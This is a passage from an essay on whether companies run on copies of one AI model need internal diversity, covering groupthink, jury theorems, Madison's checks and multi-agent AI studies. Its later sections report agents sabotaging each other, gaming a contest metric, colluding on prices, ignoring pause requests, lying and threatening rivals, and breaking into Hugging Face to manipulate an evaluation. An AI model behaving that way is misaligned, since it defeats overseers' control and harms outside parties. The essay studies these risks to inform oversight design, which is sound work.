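But Janis says that Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had widely differing assumptions about the plan, and that the consensus lasted only because they did not reveal them. Eighteen months later, after Kennedy had changed the group's procedures, much the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis, which Janis counts as a success. So in his best-known example, the group failed to use its members' different views. Copies of one model might not have different views at all, which is a separate problem.

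### What later research found

The theory of groupthink became famous with little evidence to support it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, and few of the experiments had produced the bad decisions that the theory predicts. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in one experiment. Aldag reports that only two held and that seven results were significant in the opposite direction.

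Tests have given little support to Janis's central claim that cohesion leads groups to make bad decisions. In *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, Mullen (1994) combined the results of earlier tests and found that cohesion had no significant overall effect on the quality of decisions. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies, in three of which members of cohesive groups held back their doubts less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues made groups cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem. These groups did make poor decisions, but so did groups with low cohesion and little threat.

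The evidence on leadership is better. Esser reviewed five studies of leadership. In four, groups whose leaders were directive or had a strong need for power mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions, though in the fifth, groups whose leaders pushed a plan considered more alternatives. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a quantitative study of crises, also lists a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures among five key conditions.

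Similarity is the condition that matters most for copies, but there is less evidence on it, and not enough to support the case against similar minds. In Clark McCauley's reanalysis of eight historical decisions, which Esser describes, similarity among members was one of the three best predictors of groupthink. But eight decisions are very few, and none of the experiments tested similarity separately. Esser also classed the Challenger launch as groupthink, although similarity was the one condition he did not find there.

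### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have stronger evidence that groups fail to use what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member read all of this information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

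In other groups, the researchers gave each member only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The four members together still had all eight good points, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A. Researchers call this setup a hidden profile, because the combined facts favour one option but no member can tell from their own share.

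One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had known these points from the start.

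Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favoured B and two members facts that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% when the facts tilted everyone toward B, though the difference was not significant. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided information had at least two members who already preferred it, so arguing over B and C didn't lead anyone to A.

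Later research supports this. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, describes an analysis of 72 studies with more than 17,000 participants, in which groups spent most of their time on what members already knew. Groups did better when the question had a correct answer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, take two further causes from earlier research. Members have too much to remember, and they recall best whatever supports their first impression. None of these causes is a conflict of interest, so a team whose members share one aim could have the same trouble. Copies might avoid some of it by exchanging whole files instead of talking, at least when the files are short enough to read.

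### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Even if the copies exchange every file, they may all misread the files in the same way. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If members' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

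Take five safety reviewers who each catch a serious flaw in a heater 70% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that at least three of them catch it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

and the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Now suppose that their errors are correlated, which means that they tend to make the same mistakes because they share training, information or methods. A simple way to model this is to say that with probability 0.6 all five give the same verdict, as if one had looked and the others had copied the result, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that a majority catches the flaw becomes

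0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755

and the chance that all five miss it becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.0024, or 18.1%.

| Number of reviewers | Independent: majority catches the flaw | Independent: all miss it | Correlated: majority catches the flaw | Correlated: all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.2% | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 82% | 18% |

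Correlation removes more than half of the benefit the company gained by using five reviewers instead of one, and makes a unanimous miss about 75 times as likely. Five independent reviewers do better than a million correlated ones. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, so the company would not discover the problem by testing them one at a time. The 0.6 figure is an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how often AI models err together.

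Keeping the reviewers apart does not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes between votes that do not influence one another and votes that are statistically independent. A secret ballot prevents influence but does not make votes independent, because voters may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. Copies in separate sessions likewise can't influence one another, but they all went through the same training.

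The 70% may also be an average over very different cases. Suppose five in six flaws are familiar and each reviewer catches 80% of them, while one in six is unusual and each reviewer catches only 20% of those. The average is still 70%. Even if the reviewers err independently within each kind, a majority of five catches 94% of the familiar flaws but only 6% of the unusual ones, fewer than a single reviewer would catch. With very many reviewers, the majority would catch every familiar flaw, miss every unusual one and be right 83% of the time.

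Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a version of the theorem for such cases. A larger group still judges better than a smaller one on average, but its accuracy no longer approaches certainty as it grows, because adding voters cannot make up for misleading evidence. Asking more copies may therefore help, but not with the flaws that all of them tend to miss.

The company would do somewhat better if it held back a heater whenever any reviewer objected. With this voting rule, five independent reviewers catch 99.8% of flaws, and five correlated reviewers catch 82% under the first set of assumptions. But the rule would also produce more false alarms.

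### Teams that get stuck in different places

A team designing a heater, unlike one inspecting it, has to find a good answer rather than vote on one. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that variety helps here too, even if it means the members are individually less skilled. In their theorem, each solver starts from some solution and improves it until they can find nothing better with their own methods. *The Logic of Diversity* suggests picturing the team's members taking turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck.

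In a made-up example, four possible designs score 40, 60, 80 and 100, and work is equally likely to start from any of them. The expert does best alone, but cannot improve the design that scores 80. Xenia can turn either of the two worst designs into the one that scores 80. Yusuf can improve only that one.

| Score of starting design | Expert | Xenia | Yusuf | Any number of copies of the expert | Xenia and Yusuf together |
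|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 85 | 75 | 95 | 100 |

Xenia and Yusuf are each worse than the expert, but as a team they always reach the best design. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this superadditivity because the combination can do more than its parts.

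The general theorem assumes that every solver gets stuck somewhere short of the best solution, but that wherever the team might get stuck, someone in the population can improve on that solution. It also assumes that one solver is the best on average and that the teams come from a very large pool. A large random team then almost certainly includes somebody who can make the next improvement. The team of top performers loses because a very large pool contains many copies of the best solver, so the team consists entirely of those copies, and they all get stuck in the same places.

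The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She objects that their theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. If someone can improve on each imperfect solution, then obviously a team that includes everyone will not get stuck, and clones of one solver will do no better than that solver. She also argues that Hong and Page's computer simulations show the value of randomness rather than diversity. Defenders reply that the random teams did well because their members' methods differed, and that random selection was just one way to assemble such teams.

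In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulations. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does.

For a company of copies, whether the theorem's assumptions hold matters more than how simple its mathematics is. If the weaker solvers cannot make progress where the expert gets stuck, the company should use the expert alone. Copies of an AI model also differ slightly from the theorem's clones, which always do the same thing from the same starting point. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second copy may find an improvement that the first one missed.

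### What likeness is good for

Agreement has benefits that these theorems leave out. In *Culture Clash* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen modelled firms whose members may disagree about the best course of action even though nobody has private information. In his model, shared beliefs lead to more delegation and less monitoring. A chief executive who expects the head of sales to make the same choice she would has no reason to keep the decision for herself or check up on it.

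People also work harder on a plan they believe in. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1 to the person running it, and effort e gives a good plan a chance e of success but reduces the person's payoff by ½e². Someone who thinks the plan is good with probability p will choose e = p. A manager who is 70% sure that October is right therefore puts more than twice as much effort into an October launch as one who is 30% sure. This benefit does not depend on whether October really is the right month.

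Shared beliefs also have drawbacks in Van den Steen's model. Members experiment less and collect less information, partly because they have nobody to persuade. Copies might gain less from agreement than people do, because an instance may work equally hard on any order, leaving only the benefits for delegation and monitoring. They could still suffer the full harm of collecting less information.

Familiarity can also help a group share what it knows. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to be right. When some members had clues that no one else had, groups that included people who knew one another did best, because they pooled their information. But people who know one another do not necessarily think alike, so this is only indirect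 evidence about copies.

### Different aims and different judgement

People who argue for diversity in organizations may mean diversity of aims, where members want different outcomes, or diversity of judgement, where members would reach different conclusions from the same facts even if they wanted the same outcome. An organization could have either kind without the other.

| | Similar judgement | Different judgement |
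|---|---|---|
| Same aim | Copies with the same instructions: no reason to lobby, but the same blind spots | Different AI models with the same instructions: no reason to lobby, and errors that may cancel out |
| Different aims | Copies that serve rival directors: reasons to lobby, and the same blind spots | Most human firms: reasons to lobby, and errors that may cancel out |

The theorems support only differences in judgement, not differences in aims. Condorcet's voters are all trying to find the same correct answer, and Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which of two designs is better. If the sales reviewers cared only about orders and the safety reviewers only about fires, a vote between them would show only how many of each there were. The company might do best with members who share an aim but reason differently. It might do worst with copies that serve rival directors, because the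 copies could fight over the launch date while all overlooking the same flaw.

In practice, aims and judgement are hard to separate. A head of safety who fears blame for a fire, for example, has a different aim but also a reason to look harder for faults. An instance told to find faults would likewise look in different places from one told to sell heaters, even though both have the same weights. It might therefore notice more, but it would still interpret what it found as it learned to in training.

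## The view that internal rivalry should be kept on purpose

Some writers think a company of copies should divide them deliberately, and give each part the power to obstruct the others and a reason to use it. The heater company's safety instance looks for faults because the company told it to. The company could instead end the argument over the launch date by telling every instance to get the heaters into the shops by October, but these writers think it should not. Many of them take the idea of divided power from the US Constitution and from James Madison, who defended the Constitution in newspaper essays while the states were deciding whether to ratify it.

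### Madison on faction

In *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787, Madison calls faction a "dangerous vice". He defines a faction as a group, either a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community.

Madison considers two ways to remove the causes of faction. Destroying liberty would do it, but he says that would be worse than faction itself. Giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests would also do it, but he thinks this is impracticable. He argues that people reason imperfectly, so if they are free they will form different opinions, and they become attached to those opinions out of self-love. They also have different abilities and so acquire different amounts of property, which he considers the most common and durable source of faction.

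Copying an AI model comes close to this second remedy. Instances own no property and start with the same dispositions. They would still form different opinions from different files, but they might give up those opinions more easily than people do. Madison rejected the remedy as impossible, not as harmful, so the essay leaves open what he would have thought of an organization that achieved it. His definition of faction still suggests a worry. If every instance wants to sell heaters that overheat, the company has no internal factions, but it is itself a faction in the society that buys the heaters.

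Madison thought nobody could remove the causes of faction, so he wanted to control its effects. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but he relied on the size of the country to restrain a majority. A large republic contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. If it does, its members will find it hard to organize, partly because people with a dishonest purpose distrust one another. This distrust grows with the number of people who have to agree.

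Copies might have much less of this distrust. An instance willing to falsify a test report could guess that other instances would be too. A company could therefore grow to a million copies without gaining the security that Madison expected from size.

### A will of its own

*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably written by Madison though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, argues that each department of government should have "a will of its own". Members of one department should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on other departments for their pay. They also need the legal means to resist the other departments and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", Madison writes, and an official's own interest should be tied to the rights of the office. For example, a president who defends the veto is also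 defending their own importance.

Madison allowed an exception for judges, because their job needs special qualifications, which matter more than who appoints them, and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

Madison meant rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives", and he thought angels would need no controls at all. He wanted these precautions because experience had taught people not to rely on good rulers. A developer might say the precautions no longer apply to a model with excellent values, but it would have to know that it had succeeded in giving the model those values.

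The second column of this table is an inference from how copies work.

| Madison's condition | Could copies of one model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each department has a will of its own | Partly: instructions can differ, but the dispositions come from the same training |
| Departments do not appoint one another's members | Partly: different people can write the instructions, but one developer trained every candidate |
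| Departments do not control one another's pay | Yes, if each has its own fixed budget of compute |
| Each department has the means to resist | Yes: the safety instances can have the power to stop a shipment |
| Each member has a personal motive to resist | Uncertain: an instance has no career to protect |
| Plotters distrust one another | Probably less than people do |

A company could imitate judges' tenure with a one-year ban on retraining its safety instances or rewriting their instructions. It would be harder to give those instances a motive to defend their department's powers. Madison could count on ambition because people already had it, but a developer would have to train it into the model. A model that had learned to guard its department's powers might also guard them against the company's owners.

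### One party in every branch

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged Madison's account, which NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes as an orthodoxy. They argue that politicians' ambitions are tied to their party more than to their branch. Congress and the presidency therefore check each other when different parties hold them, but when one party holds both, members of Congress have little to gain from resisting a president whose success helps them win their own seats, even though the Constitution is the same. On this view, even the courts check a national majority only when government is divided. The NYU Law article also reports that one critic thinks the thesis may be overstated in places.

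A company that puts one model in every department resembles a country in which one party permanently holds every office. The copies might be even more united than a party, whose members come from different districts and sometimes want one another's jobs. But party members know they are allies, and a sales instance and a safety instance may not see each other as allies, depending on what each identifies with. Madison's mechanism could work among copies if their roles actually give them opposed aims, but not if an aim from training or a hidden loyalty overrides those roles.

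*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) says that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. Its example is a courtroom, which works whoever the judge and attorneys are. That may be true of many jobs, but it is doubtful for jobs whose purpose is to resist somebody. If the judge and both attorneys were the defendant's brothers, every role would be filled, but few people would trust the verdict.

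### Why one investigator will not argue both sides

Economists have a separate argument for rivalry, based on getting information rather than preventing abuse. Governments have one ministry for industry and another for the environment, and courts have a prosecutor and a defence attorney, although in each case a single official could look for the truth. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole try to explain this division of roles, most fully in *Advocates* (1999). Tirole's lecture *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) contains an early version of the model.

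Suppose the heater company will launch in November unless it finds a good reason to choose October or February. An investigator can search for evidence for October, such as retailers about to cancel their orders, and for February, such as faults. Each search takes effort that the investigator values at €1,000 and finds evidence 60% of the time. If the investigator finds evidence for only one of these dates, the company moves the launch to that date. If the investigator finds evidence for both or neither, the company keeps the November date. The company cannot judge how well anyone has searched, so it pays a bonus only if the launch date moves.

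An investigator who searches on one side gets the bonus 60% of the time. One who searches on both sides gets it only when exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

The second search costs another €1,000 and makes the bonus less likely, because what it finds may cancel out the first result. No bonus is large enough to make the second search worthwhile. Tirole shows that the same is true whenever a search succeeds more than half the time, even if the two dates carry different bonuses.

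Suppose the company hires two advocates and pays one only if the company chooses October and the other only if it chooses February. If both search, each earns the bonus 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, so a bonus of about €4,170 covers the cost of searching. The company pays €2,000 on average for both searches.

If searches succeed only 40% of the time, a single investigator can be worth hiring but is expensive. The bonus has to be €12,500 to make the second search worthwhile for the investigator, so a company that cannot impose fines spends €6,000 on average for €2,000 worth of work. Two advocates would still do the same work for €2,000.

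In this model, rivalry also gives people a reason to hide evidence. A safety advocate who learns that retailers are cancelling has no reason to mention it. Tirole expects that organizations with advocates will sometimes be stuck with the status quo because one side has found nothing and the other is concealing what would hurt its case. A single investigator might hide evidence too, in order to collect the bonus. With a success rate of 60%, an investigator who searches on both sides and reports only one finding would collect it 84% of the time. That makes a second search worth doing, but in the 36% of cases where both searches succeed, the company would move its launch after seeing only half the evidence.

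This argument assumes that the company pays for the decision rather than for the evidence. If it could pay about €1,670 for each piece of good evidence, one investigator would be willing to search on both sides. A company of copies may be closer to this than a human firm, since headquarters can read a complete record of what an instance did, and an instance may search on both sides just because it is instructed to. The case for advocates would therefore be weaker for AI than for people, unless developers rewarded instances in training for getting their proposals adopted.

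Departments can also argue too much. Rotemberg and Saloner (1995), in *Overt Interfunctional Conflict (and its Reduction Through Business Strategy)*, study conflict between production departments, which want long runs of the same product, and sales departments, which want a wide range of products. Each presents arguments that damage the other's case, and the firm learns from both. But conflict can exceed the most profitable level, because neither department has a reason to stop at that level.

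### Threats that a united company cannot make

Tirole's lecture contains another argument for divided aims, which would apply even to copies that were honest and made no mistakes. Suppose an outside contractor is building a production line for the heater company and has gone over budget. Finishing the line will cost another €10 million and be worth €14 million to the company, €8 million in cash and the rest in reputation. The money already spent is gone, so a company with a single aim will pay. The contractor can foresee this, so it has less reason to keep costs down.

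The company could instead give the finance division control of any project that goes over budget, and tell it to count only cash. Finance would stop the project, since it would be paying €10 million to get back €8 million. The contractor then has a good reason to avoid an overrun. Tirole thinks this helps explain why public enterprises often answer both to a ministry that likes their projects and to a finance ministry that worries about the deficit.

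The threat fails if someone with authority over both ministries steps in and weighs everything together. In a company of copies, it would fail without anyone stepping in, because a finance instance that cared about the whole company would see that finishing was worthwhile and would pay. To make the threat believable, the company would have to give that instance a narrower aim than the company's own and not intervene in its decisions.

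### Proposals for AI organizations

The simplest way to keep one training run from shaping every department is to buy models from several developers. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), which is mainly about AI agents that do science, proposes sending their work to reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, who record their judgements before seeing one another's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* urges governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, cites as a precedent the US Department of Defense's requirement, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronic components.

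But two AI models are more likely to share a flaw than two chip plants. According to the same essay, leading developers use similar designs and training methods and overlapping data from the internet, so their models may fail together. How much it helps to mix models from different developers probably depends on where a flaw comes from. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after the company changed its reward signals, and xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Each fault was specific to one developer's model, so another developer's model might have caught it. Both models would miss a mistake in data they had both learned from. Experiments with mixed teams can measure how often models miss the same mistakes.

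Other proposals leave the choice of model open and separate the agents' mandates. *AgentCity* (2026) describes an economy of AI agents with three branches that each see different information. The agents that legislate see how well work is going but not its internal state. Those that carry out the work see their contracts but not the debates behind them. Humans act through the third branch, adjudication, where they set the rules for evaluating the agents. They can see the records and votes but cannot give orders to either of the other branches. If they fail to act on a warning, an automatic freeze stops the suspect work. Evans and colleagues want the agents' values to differ as well as their mandates, and they describe conflict as a resource, a much more favourable view than Madison's. They imagine a labour department's AI auditing a corporation's hiring algorithm and a judicial AI reviewing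 the executive's risk assessments.

Separate mandates only work if agents stay within them. Törnberg describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work in isolation, but found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. A design like *AgentCity*'s depends on both isolation and opposed mandates, but this case is better evidence about isolation because the agents were test subjects rather than appointed rivals.

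A company could also make its copies answer to different people. At the heater company, the safety instances might answer to the firm's insurer instead of its chief executive. This comes closest to what Madison had in mind, because the motive to resist would come from somebody with money at stake. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes giving several parties access to the strongest systems for a similar purpose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies the idea to a whole society, dividing power among AI, people, states and enterprises, and would let communities refuse AI deployments.

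It would also bring back the lobbying that copies were supposed to end. The insurer pays for fires and gets nothing from Christmas sales, so it would want its instances to exaggerate every fault. Those instances would still have the same blind spots as the sales instances. An arbitrator might not help much, because Törnberg warns that whoever holds such authority can be captured and that appeals may repeat the original bias unless they are independent.

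The last proposal is to keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders, which human staff sometimes do now. Törnberg would reserve decisions about purposes and acceptable risks for humans, and let agents work out how to pursue those purposes. Under this proposal, a heater company might have copies in nearly every job but keep a human head of safety who signs the release forms.

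*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that such a person would probably not remain a real check. Large organizations want to spend less on decisions, so they press reviewers to accept whatever the system recommends, until review becomes "smooth ratification". Someone who has to sign 400 forms in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably read only the summary written by a copy of the model. The paper therefore proposes judging such arrangements by whether people can still contest decisions, as well as by accuracy. The company could test this by including, without warning, a form for a heater that it knows overheats. It would also have to give the head of safety fewer forms and a way to see the test bench without relying on a copy's account.

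## Do copies of one model keep the same goal in different roles?

A company can use safety instances to check its sales instances only if copies of a model can really oppose one another, but Dai's argument for giant companies assumes that copies share the same goal. In 2026, researchers saw copies of Claude with incompatible instructions sabotage one another's work, and saw agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone join forces. Much of this difference in behavior seems to come from the agents' tasks, though training also played a part.

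### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three instances of the same Claude model. Each instance had its own virtual machine and instructions to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared machine in a new programming language. Each had to use a different language, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model they tested.

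All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged the other instances' work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one of the three instances locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. According to the blog Hyrax, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force.

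Instances could make a truce once they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many then apologized, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% is based only on how the runs ended, and in some Mythos 5 runs, one instance first locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concluded that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner.

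In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these, the instance assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two instances lost the contest and gave up the tasks their users had set them. The Rust instance lobbied much as members of human firms do, and its instructions alone were enough to give it a motive.

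Copies with identical weights do not necessarily share a goal. The instances fought partly because an instance that doesn't know about the others can easily mistake their work for an attack. But by the time of the contest the instances understood the situation, and the Rust instance still tried to win. Their instructions had given them different aims as well as different information.

Nobody gave the three instances a common purpose, which a real company would have. The heater company, for example, could tell both divisions that the company's interest comes first. The experiment is closer to a company whose sales instances answer only to the sales director and whose safety instances answer only to the safety director. Every run used copies of a single model, so the results can't show whether three different models would have conflicted more.

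Since every model faced the same situation, the gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 presumably comes from how Anthropic trained them. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a similar spread in a game where each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to give to its group. In groups that each ran on one model, with no manager and no messages, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. The Qwen agents were copies with a shared disposition to look after themselves, so each kept all its tokens. Even the Claude agents gave only 10 tokens on average. If a token was worth more to the group than to its owner, as is usual in such games, each member of a team in the economists' sense would have given all 20.

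### Groups that split along their labels

A role usually comes with a name as well as instructions, and names alone can divide a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents played two games. In one, they had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted agents out one at a time until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The agents ran on three to five model families from different developers. Each group won or lost as a whole, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

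In some experiments the agents saw which model family each of them belonged to. In others the researchers shuffled the names, so an agent running on Qwen might be labelled Gemma. Agents agreed more with others that had the same label, and the groups split along the labels in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled names. The groups did not split in any of the 12 experiments without labels. When the researchers used colours such as teal and coral instead of family names, the groups split by colour.

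The splits could be strong. On a scale from 0 (the camps were unrelated to the labels) to 1 (they matched the labels exactly), groups without labels scored between 0.02 and 0.08, while groups with true family names scored 0.24 to 0.53 when electing a leader and 0.55 to 0.76 when voting agents out. Across these cooperative tasks, groups with labels needed 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Groups with labels were also about 10% less likely to be right on a test of difficult science questions, where each group submitted its elected leader's answer.

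All of these groups mixed several models, so the claim that copies of one model would split by department name is an inference. The shuffled labels make it more plausible, because the camps followed the labels the agents saw much more closely than the models they actually ran on. But the agents in the two games had little else to go on. A shared label is an easy reason to vote for a candidate when nothing else distinguishes the candidates, whereas copies deciding on a launch date would have test reports and orders to consider. Copies that knew they were copies would also have one label in common.

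Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels and telling agents only what each one can do. A company could easily hide model names this way, but departments would be harder to hide, because a sales instance that needs a test report has to know where to ask for it.

### Camps that form from different evidence

Copies can also divide when they have the same aim and no labels. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and had the agents talk in random pairs about which country it belonged to. They tested groups of different sizes in which every agent ran on GPT-4o. Small groups sometimes all settled on the same wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they split more often between the right country and a plausible rival. In one example, a group of four lacked enough evidence, a group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and a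 group of 64 split between France and Peru. Average accuracy was also highest with 16 agents.

Pavlova and Tanaka's explanation is that a larger group is more likely to include agents with clear evidence on each side, who keep their opinions whatever the others tell them. Suppose that each instance at the heater company reads one test report. Of all the reports, 20% clearly point to a fault, 10% clearly suggest that the heater is safe, and the rest are inconclusive. The chance that a group of n instances has at least one clear report on each side is

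1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 0.7ⁿ

This comes to 17% for four instances, 79% for 16 and 99.9% for 64. In the simplest version of Pavlova and Tanaka's model, instances with inconclusive reports copy the opinion of whoever they talk to. In a large group, the share who believe there is a fault would then stay near two-thirds, with the other third believing there is none.

The agents in these camps all want to name the right country, but they disagree about which one it is. They could send only short messages and could not show one another their pieces of the flag. A company could remove this cause of division by letting every instance read every report. Otherwise, its managers might mistake a disagreement over evidence for a conflict between departments.

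### Separate agents that joined forces

The clearest evidence of unity comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own problem to solve. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that work on AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 95% of the agents that joined the intrusion were instances of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

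The agents organized themselves, with some looking for weaknesses and others coordinating. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agreed to risk or give up their own tasks to get information for the others. This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected of superorganisms, but these agents often had less to lose than it seems, because many believed that their own task was already impossible or that they had spoiled their chance of passing it.

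OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked on whatever might be useful to the group. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent told it to. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part.

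Wijk and his co-authors had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about how the evaluation would score them and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. If the figures are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem and one solution might work for all of them. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one instance could finish its task only if the other two failed.

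Training probably made the agents more likely to cooperate. OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from training in which they had worked together. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained the internal model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". This fits a suggestion by a commenter on Kulveit's essay that such training may teach a model to act as one part of a larger agent. Shared weights cannot be the whole explanation, because instances of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined.

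About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board joined the intrusion, but that share is a poor guide to how many copies would join such an effort in an ordinary company. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI was also running the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Still, Anderson describes a similar case with another developer's model, which he considers less serious. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

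Even copies with rival instructions may cooperate when cooperating is profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, perhaps partly because copies tend to make the same choices.

This is a problem for anyone who wants departments to check one another. The heater company's sales and safety instances might disagree about the launch date. But if one automatic system scored them all, they would all gain from a way to fool it, and their opposed instructions would not stop them from sharing that method.

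### What further training changes

In all of these cases, the agents' roles came from their instructions or circumstances. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each department could divide the agents further or bring them closer together.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it also began to give harmful advice on other subjects. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for the code for a class on computer security. The first model seems to have learned something about its own character from the purpose of the code, as well as how to write it. The examples used to train the heater company's sales fine-tune would therefore matter a great deal. If it learned to sell heaters by hiding their faults, it might also become less honest with the safety division.

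In a more recent case, Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. So a company that trains one model to be good at business and another to inspect products might end up with departments that differ in how honest they are. Giving both departments the same instructions would not be enough to fix this.

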